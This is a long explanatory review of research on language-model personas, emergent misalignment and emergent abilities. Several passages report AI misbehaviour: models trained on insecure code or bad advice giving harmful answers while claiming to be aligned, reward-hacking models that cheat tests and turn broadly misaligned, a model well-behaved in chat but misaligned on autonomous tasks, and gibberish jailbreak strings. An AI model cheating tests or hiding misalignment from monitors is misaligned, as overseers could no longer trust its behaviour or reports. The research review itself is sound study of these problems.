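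The Assistant Axis is the direction most relevant to the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the Assistant's position on it is "somewhat fragile", because certain prompts and some ordinary conversations can shift it. Marks and colleagues add that the Assistant is at one extreme, close to helpful professional people, and that pushing a model toward the other extreme seems to make it stop identifying itself as an AI. The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters with similar traits. Its presence there is better evidence for selection than the villain features are, because the axis concerns the character that companies train for.

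Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment needs such directions. The Qwen model read the same replies after two different introductions, one calling the speaker dangerously reckless and the other calling the speaker careful, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked the shared directions while training the model on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to the model without that training raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

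The second result is easier to interpret. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data, so the zero may partly mean that the training failed. Nadaf found the directions in a model that had already been post-trained, so it is unclear whether they came from pre-training.

### How consistent is the character?

If training on bad examples turns the Assistant into a villain, we might expect it to act like one in every situation. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of a larger Qwen model on six kinds of harmful examples. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and repeatedly asked it whether it was more like an AI described as aligned or one described as misaligned.

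| Training examples | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs | How often it chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The versions trained on code, security and legal advice often behaved badly but always identified with the well-behaved AI. When the insecure-code version had to pick out its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time for its harmless answers but only 14% of the time for its most harmful ones.

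A defender of the persona selection model can correctly say that some villains are hypocrites, but the theory doesn't predict which kind of training will produce a hypocrite and which an open villain. The difference matters for monitoring, because asking the model about itself would catch only three of the six.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, raise a different problem. They conclude that training a model on insecure code damages its ability to portray different characters, as well as moving the Assistant towards a darker one. They asked four models to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times as each of 100 characters. After training on insecure code, the share of GPT-4o's answers at one end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Answers also became less consistent when the same character faced the same question again.

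The control limits this conclusion, because 48% of GPT-4o's answers were already extreme after training on secure code, and secure code accounted for much of the loss of consistency across the four models. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't fall detectably, so the damage seems to affect the portrayal of characters more than overall ability. The word "selection" is not quite accurate, because it suggests choosing from a cast that stays the same.

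Assistants can also be poor at playing a new part on request. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. People tended to explore and then cycle through the recipes they had learned, whereas GPT-5 often kept brewing one it had already mastered. Molinaro and colleagues then told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the human participants, who were university students. GPT-5 changed little, while Gemini changed too much and became less repetitive than the students. In the study of reviews described earlier, elaborate instructions also did little to help models imitate individual authors.

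These results are evidence against the idea that a post-trained model can play anyone on request. They are weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which is about the character that post-training has made dominant. If that character is firmly in place, a model asked to act as a student may produce the Assistant's idea of a student. Running the same game on a base model, with a transcript that appears to come from a real student, would help show whether the model can't portray the student or whether post-training interferes.

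### Can the theory explain too much?

Marks and colleagues list several kinds of behaviour that no human-like character should show. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologised and said the equation was true. Researchers have also found strings of gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

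Their explanation is that the network tries to portray the Assistant but does so badly. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist thinks it does, so the error reflects the novelist's knowledge rather than the character's. For 3 + 5, they suggest that the network has learned conflicting things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums. They compare the gibberish to getting the novelist drunk.

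Each explanation is reasonable, but together they could make the theory impossible to refute, because any human-like behaviour can be attributed to the character and any other behaviour to faults in the network. Marks and colleagues do say that dialogue would count against the theory if it served some purpose other than portraying the character, such as carrying a coded message in numbers.

Their explanations can also be tested separately. If the network can't count letters, it should miscount them for every character, including a spelling teacher in a story. If it counts correctly for the teacher and fails only for the Assistant, lack of ability is the wrong explanation. Gibberish that interferes with the portrayal of the Assistant should also interfere with other characters. Experiments like these would do more to make the theory convincing than another list of behaviour that fits it.

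### Is anyone behind the character?

A popular drawing shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, wearing a smiling mask. The monster represents the network, and the mask represents the Assistant. In the strongest version of this view, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Studying the Assistant would then be of limited use, because the network could stop playing it.

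The opposite view compares the network to an operating system, the software that runs a computer's other programs. On this view, the network runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. Any goal the product pursues belongs to the Assistant, and there is no other agent to worry about.

One way to compare the two views is to look at what the network writes when the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, and the model continued it as if it were part of a programmer's file. When users ask an assistant to repeat one word many times, it can drift into text that resembles its training data. No alien goal appears in either case, which is evidence against the strong shoggoth view. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a shoggoth that was good at hiding its goals could produce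 the same text.

Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the strict operating-system view. In a text written in the user's voice, the user is about to toss a coin and will ask for help with a probability question if it lands heads, or with poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it favoured whichever result led to the task that the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

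The coin would be fair in a neutral simulation, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's preferences may have spread to everything the network writes. Someone who favors the shoggoth analogy would say that the network itself has acquired those preferences. The experiment can't settle which description is better, but it shows that we can't treat the network as a pure predictor with one character added.

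They also describe a position in between, in which the network has no overall plan but has learned a simple rule for switching between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray Alice, who knows the results and lies about them, or it might normally portray Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the product misleads its users although no character is lying, so a test for dishonest characters would not detect the problem.

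### When reward outweighs the character

All of this evidence depends on how far post-training has moved a model from its base. Developers often limit that distance with a penalty. They adjust the model to maximise

average reward − β × D

where D measures how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If p is the old probability of a reply and q the new one, D is the average of ln(q/p) over the new model's replies. For any particular prompt, the best possible result has a simple form:

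new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, we divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies. The base model rarely gives reply A, but A earns the reward.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplied out, β = 1 | 0.1 × 2.718 ≈ 0.27 | 0.9 |
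| New probability, β = 1 | 23% | 77% |
| Multiplied out, β = 0.1 | 0.1 × 22,026 ≈ 2,203 | 0.9 |
| New probability, β = 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.04% |

In this formula, exp(reward/β) has the same role as the misspelling in the table for the expert and the novice. At β = 1, the reward resembles modest evidence about who is speaking, and the base model's preference for B is still visible. "Selecting a character" fairly describes this kind of change.

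At β = 0.1, it hardly matters that B was more likely under the base model. With a still weaker penalty, the reward can make the model give replies that almost nobody in the training data would have written. If the old probability of A is one in a million, its new probability is about 2% at β = 0.1 but 99.8% at β = 0.05. Knowing what the training rewarded is more useful for predicting what such a model will do than asking what kind of person the Assistant is.

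The formula also shows which parts of a character can persist through training. If two replies earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, however small β is. If developers reward a coding model only for passing tests, for example, the reward determines whether its code works, but the base model's habits still determine whether it apologises for an error or jokes about it. A character can therefore still explain the manner of a reply whose content comes from the reward.

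Real training departs from this ideal because the same weights produce the replies to every prompt. Rewarding bad code can change the answer to a question about dictators, even though nobody rewarded that answer. The formula alone doesn't predict this spillover, and the main achievement of the persona selection model is to explain it.

Some evidence suggests that the explanation extends to reward training in realistic conditions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by cheating, for instance by getting code to pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat became misaligned more broadly, but not when the researchers had first trained them on documents that removed the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. One would expect this result if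 the broader misalignment depends on what cheating implies about the character.

In the same work, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation after standard safety training but was still misaligned when it carried out tasks on its own. Someone who knew the Assistant only from chatting with it would have wrongly predicted how it would behave on those tasks.

Marks and colleagues accept that much more reward training could weaken their persona selection model, and the companies' figures suggest that reward training's share of training is growing. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so reward can produce skilled, goal-directed behaviour with no character to draw on. It is uncertain whether reward does this in language models. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar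 forms of encryption, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. They also say that the persona selection model didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

The LessWrong post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but considers it a poor basis for the safety of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The training data contains no real example of such a system, so a network that becomes superintelligent through reward training would have to extrapolate from a character who was never in that position. The post argues that people's values develop through a different process from reward training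 on mathematics and code, so the result is unlikely to be what a wiser and more intelligent human would want.

One reader replied that humans who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either, so the objection may apply to every route to superintelligence. Another expected the motives that developers strengthen early in training to persist as a model improves, which makes it important to get them right before the model becomes very capable. The formula partly supports both sides, since strong training can override the original character in the behaviours that the reward measures, while the character's other habits can last. We can't use the formula to predict how a network would apply those habits to situations that no character in its training data has faced.

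Most of the experiments supporting the persona selection model used GPT-4o or open models of similar or lesser ability, so they can't settle the critic's objection. Developers could come closer to settling it by finding persona vectors in a base model and checking at intervals during reward training how well those vectors still predict and control the model's behaviour. If the vectors steadily lost their effect as training went on, the Assistant would be turning into something other than a character from the training data.

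## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The comparisons with parrots, JPEGs, simulators and actors all describe a single finished model. Researchers use another borrowed word, "emergence", to describe what changes as developers build larger models. In 2022 it became the usual name for abilities that seem to appear all at once.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of test scores against model size, the line stays near the level of random guessing until some critical size, then climbs well above that level. They compare this to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

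Many of their examples come from base models tested with few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one. The weights stay the same, so the model has to work out the task from the solved problems. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The best-known case is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of these sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The loss did not signal this jump, since by Barak's figures it fell only modestly between the last two models. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a season's average temperature, which is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

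Researchers were also wrong about what models needed to gain a missing ability. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

Factors other than size also matter. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance but LaMDA (another Google model) and GPT-3 did not, although both had more than twice as many parameters. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data. Ganguli and colleagues worry that harmful abilities could also appear abruptly, in which case tests on small models would not reveal them in advance.

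### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. The table applies this formula to five imaginary models, from smallest to largest.

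| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the share of correct answers, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the smallest model has about a 91% chance of getting none right, so it would seem to have no ability.

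Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens aren't independent, but we can still use the formula for a rough check on the addition case. If we treat each answer as three independent digits and take 1% as the score at 6 billion parameters, the cube roots of 1%, 8% and 80% give accuracies per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Progress in accuracy per digit then slows, from about 19 points for each doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters to about 13 points for each doubling after that. Progress in the share of whole answers that are right speeds up over the same ranges, from about 6 points per doubling to about 19.

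Wei and colleagues had already considered this kind of explanation. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models that scored close to chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because many jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Multiple-choice marking can also create a jump, because a model gets the mark only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct one's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from zero to full marks. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, is smoother and improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

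Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers but counted how many tokens someone would have to add, remove or change to correct each one. On this measure, larger models improved steadily, without sudden jumps. Even when they scored whole answers, they found by using more questions that the smallest models did better than chance.

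They then looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most five of its 39 preferred measures showed signs of a jump. Over 92% of the emergent abilities on Wei's hand-compiled list appeared under just two measures, multiple-choice marking and an exact match with the correct answer. They also warned that some jumps could appear by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about ten families of models give nearly 90,000 combinations in which somebody could find one.

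Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported cases. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They saw the same effect in networks that recognise handwritten characters when they counted a success only if the network classified several characters in a row correctly.

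These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but other jumps may have other causes. The paper acknowledges that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of measure.

### Jumps that remain

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubt that counting wrong tokens is a sensible way to mark arithmetic. If a model gives 2,724 as the sum of 4,237 and 5,487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 below the correct total of 9,724. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues switched to a logarithmic scale for the graphs that score whole answers. On such a scale, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 1% to 10%.

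They also object that the BIG-Bench analysis counted a set of results as a jump only if the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the typical change from one model to the next. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gap would be only 8.5 times the typical change. That cut-off does seem too strict, but Wei's hand-compiled list doesn't depend on it, and most of the jumps on that list still appear under only two measures.

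The choice of measure also depends on what people need. Someone who asks for a sum or a working program needs the whole answer to be right. When accuracy per token rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, the share of fully correct answers can rise from 35% to 90%, which may be enough to make the model useful to that person. Accuracy on whole answers is therefore the better measure of when a model becomes useful or dangerous, while accuracy per token is more helpful for forecasting when that will happen.

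Some jumps persist under smoother measures. Du and others trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), testing them repeatedly during training. Berti and colleagues report that the models' results on MMLU and C-Eval, two broad tests of knowledge, still jumped under both the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. A pass mark can't explain these changes because the measures are continuous.

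Luck in training may explain part of the disagreement. A network starts with random weights, so two networks of the same size trained on the same data can turn out differently. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhao and others, who trained 200 to 250 small networks of each size on counting and addition. Near the size where the ability appeared, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose smoothly. Zhao's team also found separate groups among language models that they had partly reset and retrained, even when they used a continuous measure of performance.

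Suppose networks that succeed score 90% and those that fail score 10%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 26% to 42%, 58% and 74%. But if a company trains one network of each size, each will score either 10% or 90%, perhaps in the order 10, 10, 90, 90. The jump in that series is real, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck.

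A model's limited capacity may also cause abilities to appear suddenly. Gu and others (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up too little of the mixture, a model learned almost none of the facts in them, even after reading each biography thousands of times. Above a threshold it began to learn them, and model size had a similar threshold. Both changes appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure.

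Gu and others explain this by comparing a network to someone packing a bag, who takes the items with the most value for the space they fill. Common patterns in web text lower the loss more than rare facts do, so a small network uses all its capacity on them. Once a network is large enough to have capacity left over, it starts storing the rare facts too.

### Loss thresholds and in-context learning

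Du and others propose defining emergence by pre-training loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. On several of their twelve tests, including one of school mathematics, scores stayed close to chance until the loss fell below a threshold. The threshold didn't depend on the model's size, so a small model with enough training can acquire an ability at the same loss as a larger one.

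This definition helps to explain why the loss is predictable when the size at which an ability appears is not. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that even an enormous model would have, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability needs a loss below η, it appears when

N > N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

With invented values of 100 million for N₀ and 0.5 for α, an ability whose threshold η is 0.1 above L∞ appears at 100 million / 0.1², or 10 billion parameters. If the threshold is 0.2 above L∞, the ability appears at 2.5 billion. An error of 0.1 in estimating the threshold therefore changes the predicted size by a factor of four, and a smaller α would make the factor larger.

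But two models with the same loss can still have different abilities. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Elhady and others trained Llama 2 7B further on Basque, with or without some English mixed in. Both versions became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the one trained with English improved abruptly on multiple-choice tests, by eight points. The Basque-only version had lost nearly all its in-context learning ability within the first 2,000 training steps.

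In-context learning may account for many of the abilities on the 2022 list. Lu and others tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Berti and colleagues report that without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than chance on all but two. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which mostly requires memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) summarise the explanation as larger models getting predictably better at using examples, together with the effects of post-training on following instructions.

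If this is right, dozens of abilities seemed to appear suddenly because larger models got better at learning from a prompt, which made many tasks possible at about the same time. Researchers would still have to explain why in-context learning improves with size. Berti and colleagues also question how much the result applies to recent models, which do far better on difficult tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a model with examples, with only an instruction, and with neither before crediting an ability to pre-training.

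### Predicting abilities in advance

One way to predict an ability is to measure it while it is still very weak. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 will score zero on almost any ordinary test. Hu and others (2023) instead let a model keep trying until it succeeded, so they could estimate very low success rates and extend the trend to larger models. Snell and others (2024) gave small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They used the size of that shift to predict when models without the extra training would acquire the ability.

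Both methods have been shown to work only over a limited range of scales, according to Berti and colleagues. Hu and others tested models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. The method of Snell and others works only up to about four times the scale of the models it starts from. A third method predicts a model's loss from its computing budget, then predicts its test scores from the loss. Its errors were about 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion.

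Multiple-choice scores are particularly hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If the right option has a probability of 0.3, the model's answer is scored as correct when the most likely wrong option has 0.2 but wrong when it has 0.4, so a forecaster has to predict both probabilities. A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo found that as models grew, their scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while their scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. At first these changes cancelled out, and the average jumped once both scores were rising. By fitting the easy and hard questions separately, Wu and Lo predicted such jumps better than the usual method.

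Some work from 2025 makes more detailed predictions. Gu and others derive how often a fact has to appear in the training data before a model with M parameters will learn it. The required frequency is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. Since α is positive, doubling the model's size more than halves the number of times a fact has to appear. The rule also held for facts from Wikipedia in several families of open models. It is less useful for skills such as planning or programming, which can't be counted as separate items.

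Li and others (2025) followed a model with 7 billion parameters during pre-training. It kept improving on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge long after its training loss had levelled off. The model sends each token through only some of its parts, and the researchers measured how consistent these routes were. Their measures correlated with test accuracy much more strongly than the loss did, with correlations above 0.97. Developers could use them to notice an ability forming during a training run, but not to predict it before the run begins.

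Zhao's results on luck suggest that developers should forecast a model's abilities as probabilities. Before training a large model, a developer might estimate a 60% chance that the model will be able to do a certain task, instead of naming the size at which the ability will appear.

### Single tasks and averages

Average scores over many tasks usually rise much more smoothly than scores on single tasks. If 100 tasks each go from complete failure to complete success at a different model size, their average score rises one percentage point at a time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, has risen fairly steadily since 2024. Individual tasks can still improve abruptly while the index rises steadily, and a developer can't use the index to predict which tasks the next model will master.

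Averaging scores across tasks doesn't always remove a jump. MMLU covers 57 subjects, yet its average score was one of the main examples of a sudden jump in Wei and colleagues' paper. Scores in all the subjects would jump together if they depended on one skill, such as matching an answer to its letter on a multiple-choice test.

Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed the scores of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. None of its twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. This is good evidence that models as a whole improve gradually, but weaker evidence about any one family, because combining families that jump at different sizes would also produce a gradual curve.

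### Which claims survive?

"Emergent" can mean that an ability is sudden, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody trained the model to have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that writers use the word in all three senses, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim that new abilities appear suddenly is only partly supported, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as contested. Many of the jumps reported in 2022 depend on the scoring rule, and the published comparisons often leave large gaps between model sizes. But the thresholds for learning rare facts and the split between successful and failed training runs show up in continuous measures, so scoring can't be the whole explanation.

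People failed to foresee many of these abilities, as the suggestions for fixing GPT-3 on Word in Context show. But researchers have successfully predicted abilities from smaller models over limited ranges, so the claim that nobody can do this is no longer tenable in general. Berti and colleagues cite a study of BIG-Bench results in which emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not impossible. Nobody has yet shown that such methods work reliably for an unfamiliar ability in a much larger model.

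The claim that nobody trained for these abilities was mostly true of base models in 2022. OpenAI didn't set out to teach GPT-3 to add, although the training data contained sums and pre-training rewards a model for giving the correct next digit a high probability. For current assistants, the claim is false for much of mathematics and programming, which developers reward directly. It still holds for side effects, such as the malicious answers that models gave after training on insecure code. Those answers appeared after narrow training in models that were already large, so an ability that nobody trained for doesn't have to come from growth in size.

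## Is it a complex system with emergent order?

In an older sense from physics and complexity science, a system shows "emergence" when its huge number of parts also has a simple description at a larger scale, whether or not anything happens suddenly. A language model would fit this definition if a few summary variables could explain what its billions of weights do together.

### More is different

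A glass of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules. Recording the position and velocity of each one at a single moment would take about 5 × 10²⁵ numbers. But if water is flowing slowly and steadily through a pipe, you can calculate the flow rate from just four: the pressure difference between the pipe's ends, the pipe's length and radius, and the water's viscosity. A pipe with twice the radius carries sixteen times as much water at the same pressure difference, regardless of how the individual molecules move.

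Replacing many detailed variables with a few that still predict the system is called coarse-graining. Let x be the complete state of the molecules and X the summary variables. The summary is a good one if

P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, xₜ) ≈ P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

This means that someone who knows the summary now can predict the next one almost as well as someone who also knows what every molecule is doing. A set of rules that uses only summary variables, such as fluid dynamics, is called an effective theory. Krakauer and colleagues argue that any claim of emergence requires at least a shorter, predictive description of this kind. They point out that engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics, and economists predict recessions, imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates without following every person in the economy.

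The physicist Philip Anderson summed up the idea in the title of a 1972 article, "More Is Different". Anderson described how large collections of atoms can lose the symmetry of the laws that govern them. Those laws are the same in every direction, for example, yet a bar magnet is magnetised in one direction. To describe the magnet, physicists need a variable for how well its atoms line up, which has no meaning for a single atom.

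In 2022, Wei and colleagues cited Anderson when they defined emergence as a change in quantity that leads to a change in quality. Their definition leaves out the shorter description, which Krakauer and colleagues say is missing from almost all discussions of emergence in language models.

Other scientists define emergence more loosely. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) requires only that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. By this definition, language models have emergent abilities, because no single weight can write a sentence. But so does a pocket calculator, because none of its transistors can add, so we learn little about language models by calling them emergent in this sense.

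Philosophers call a property weakly emergent if it is surprising but someone could in principle derive it from the parts and their interactions. They call it strongly emergent if even complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough to derive it. There is no obvious reason to think language models have strongly emergent properties, since a computer calculates every probability from the weights and the text.

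### Where does the order come from?

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. This effect results from many silicon and oxygen atoms bonding in the same few ways. No single atom can produce it, and nobody designed quartz to have it. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts produce complex order.

They contrast it with "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model absorbs order from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight individually to fit an enormous body of text, so the order in a model's output may already have been in the text. The more information about the world the text contains, the less remarkable it is that a model trained on it can do many things.

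Absorbed order can still be emergent. Birds evolved the habits of keeping their distance, matching direction and staying together, and those habits produce a flock that avoids obstacles as a group. But biologists can describe both the habits of each bird and the resulting movement of the flock. An equivalent account of a language model would describe both what happens among the weights and the larger-scale variables that result.

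Behaviour alone can't show that a network has emergent order. A network could use a separate piece of machinery for each regularity in its training data. It might perform very well, but no description much shorter than the full list of weights would explain how. A sudden improvement isn't enough either. A program that lacks its final loop may fail every test and then pass them all once a programmer adds it, and Krakauer and colleagues don't count that as emergence.

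### Five conditions

They propose five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone calls a property emergent: scaling, criticality, compression, novel bases and generalisation.

Scaling means that adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that can be described more briefly. Jumps in benchmark scores don't establish this, because the scores don't measure internal organisation. Some researchers have pointed to double descent as evidence, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Krakauer and colleagues reject this evidence because ordinary statistical curve-fitting can produce the same pattern. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistical structure of a network's weights changed qualitatively at the peak of the error. Krakauer and colleagues accept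 this as an emergent capability, but the network was convolutional, a type used mainly for images, not a language model.

Compression means that the system forms a condensed internal model and uses it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, the network that learned to track a game board from lists of moves. The board is an ideal summary variable for this task because the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. They call it only a possible case, partly because the network may track the board with a patchwork of narrow rules, which would compress less. That doubt is reasonable, but they are too sceptical when they say there is only weak evidence that the board representation causes the network's predictions. When Li and colleagues edited that representation, the predictions followed the edited board in nearly all of their tests.

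A novel basis is a small "alphabet" of elements that the system discovers and combines to represent many things. Krakauer and colleagues say that researchers know little about whether language models have one. The search that found GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature used 2.1 million features, which is not a small alphabet.

Generalisation means success in situations that differ in kind from those in training. Outsiders have difficulty establishing this when they don't know what was in the training data, and several abilities that people called emergent later turned out to be fragile. As evidence for generalisation, Krakauer and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on language could continue the numerical behaviour of physical systems without further training.

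They judge the evidence provocative but incomplete. The remaining condition, criticality, is a rapid change, such as a phase transition, that reorganises the system so that it needs a new description. The best evidence for it comes from watching networks during training.

### Grammar arrives in two steps

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) follows the training of BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Like GPT, BERT is a transformer, a network that moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. One may connect a verb to its object, and another a noun to its adjective.

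In three training runs that started from different random weights, this specialisation appeared abruptly, at about the same time in each run, as the loss began to drop steeply. The drop took place between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Later in the drop, BERT also became much better at BLiMP, a grammar test in which it must give the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Both changes remained abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures.

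Chen and colleagues tested whether scores on the grammar test depended on the specialised heads by adding a loss term that rewarded or penalised the specialisation. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Training | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Specialisation encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Specialisation suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
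| Specialisation suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the specialised heads clearly damaged the model's grammar. But the model without them kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have found other ways to handle much of the test. Encouraging the specialisation made the model worse at predicting words without improving its grammar score, which suggests that the specialisation competes with other useful methods.

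Krakauer and colleagues single out this study as a candidate for emergence through scaling, because an internal structure forms as performance improves and seems to allow a simpler description. The complexity measurements only partly fit this account, because the network's complexity fell steeply just before the specialised heads appeared but then rose until the grammar scores began to improve.

### Induction heads

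Another structure, the induction head, forms early in the training of models that predict the next token. If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later contains "Mrs" again, the induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the one before it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that had never appeared together before.

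*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers at Anthropic. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high at the later position.

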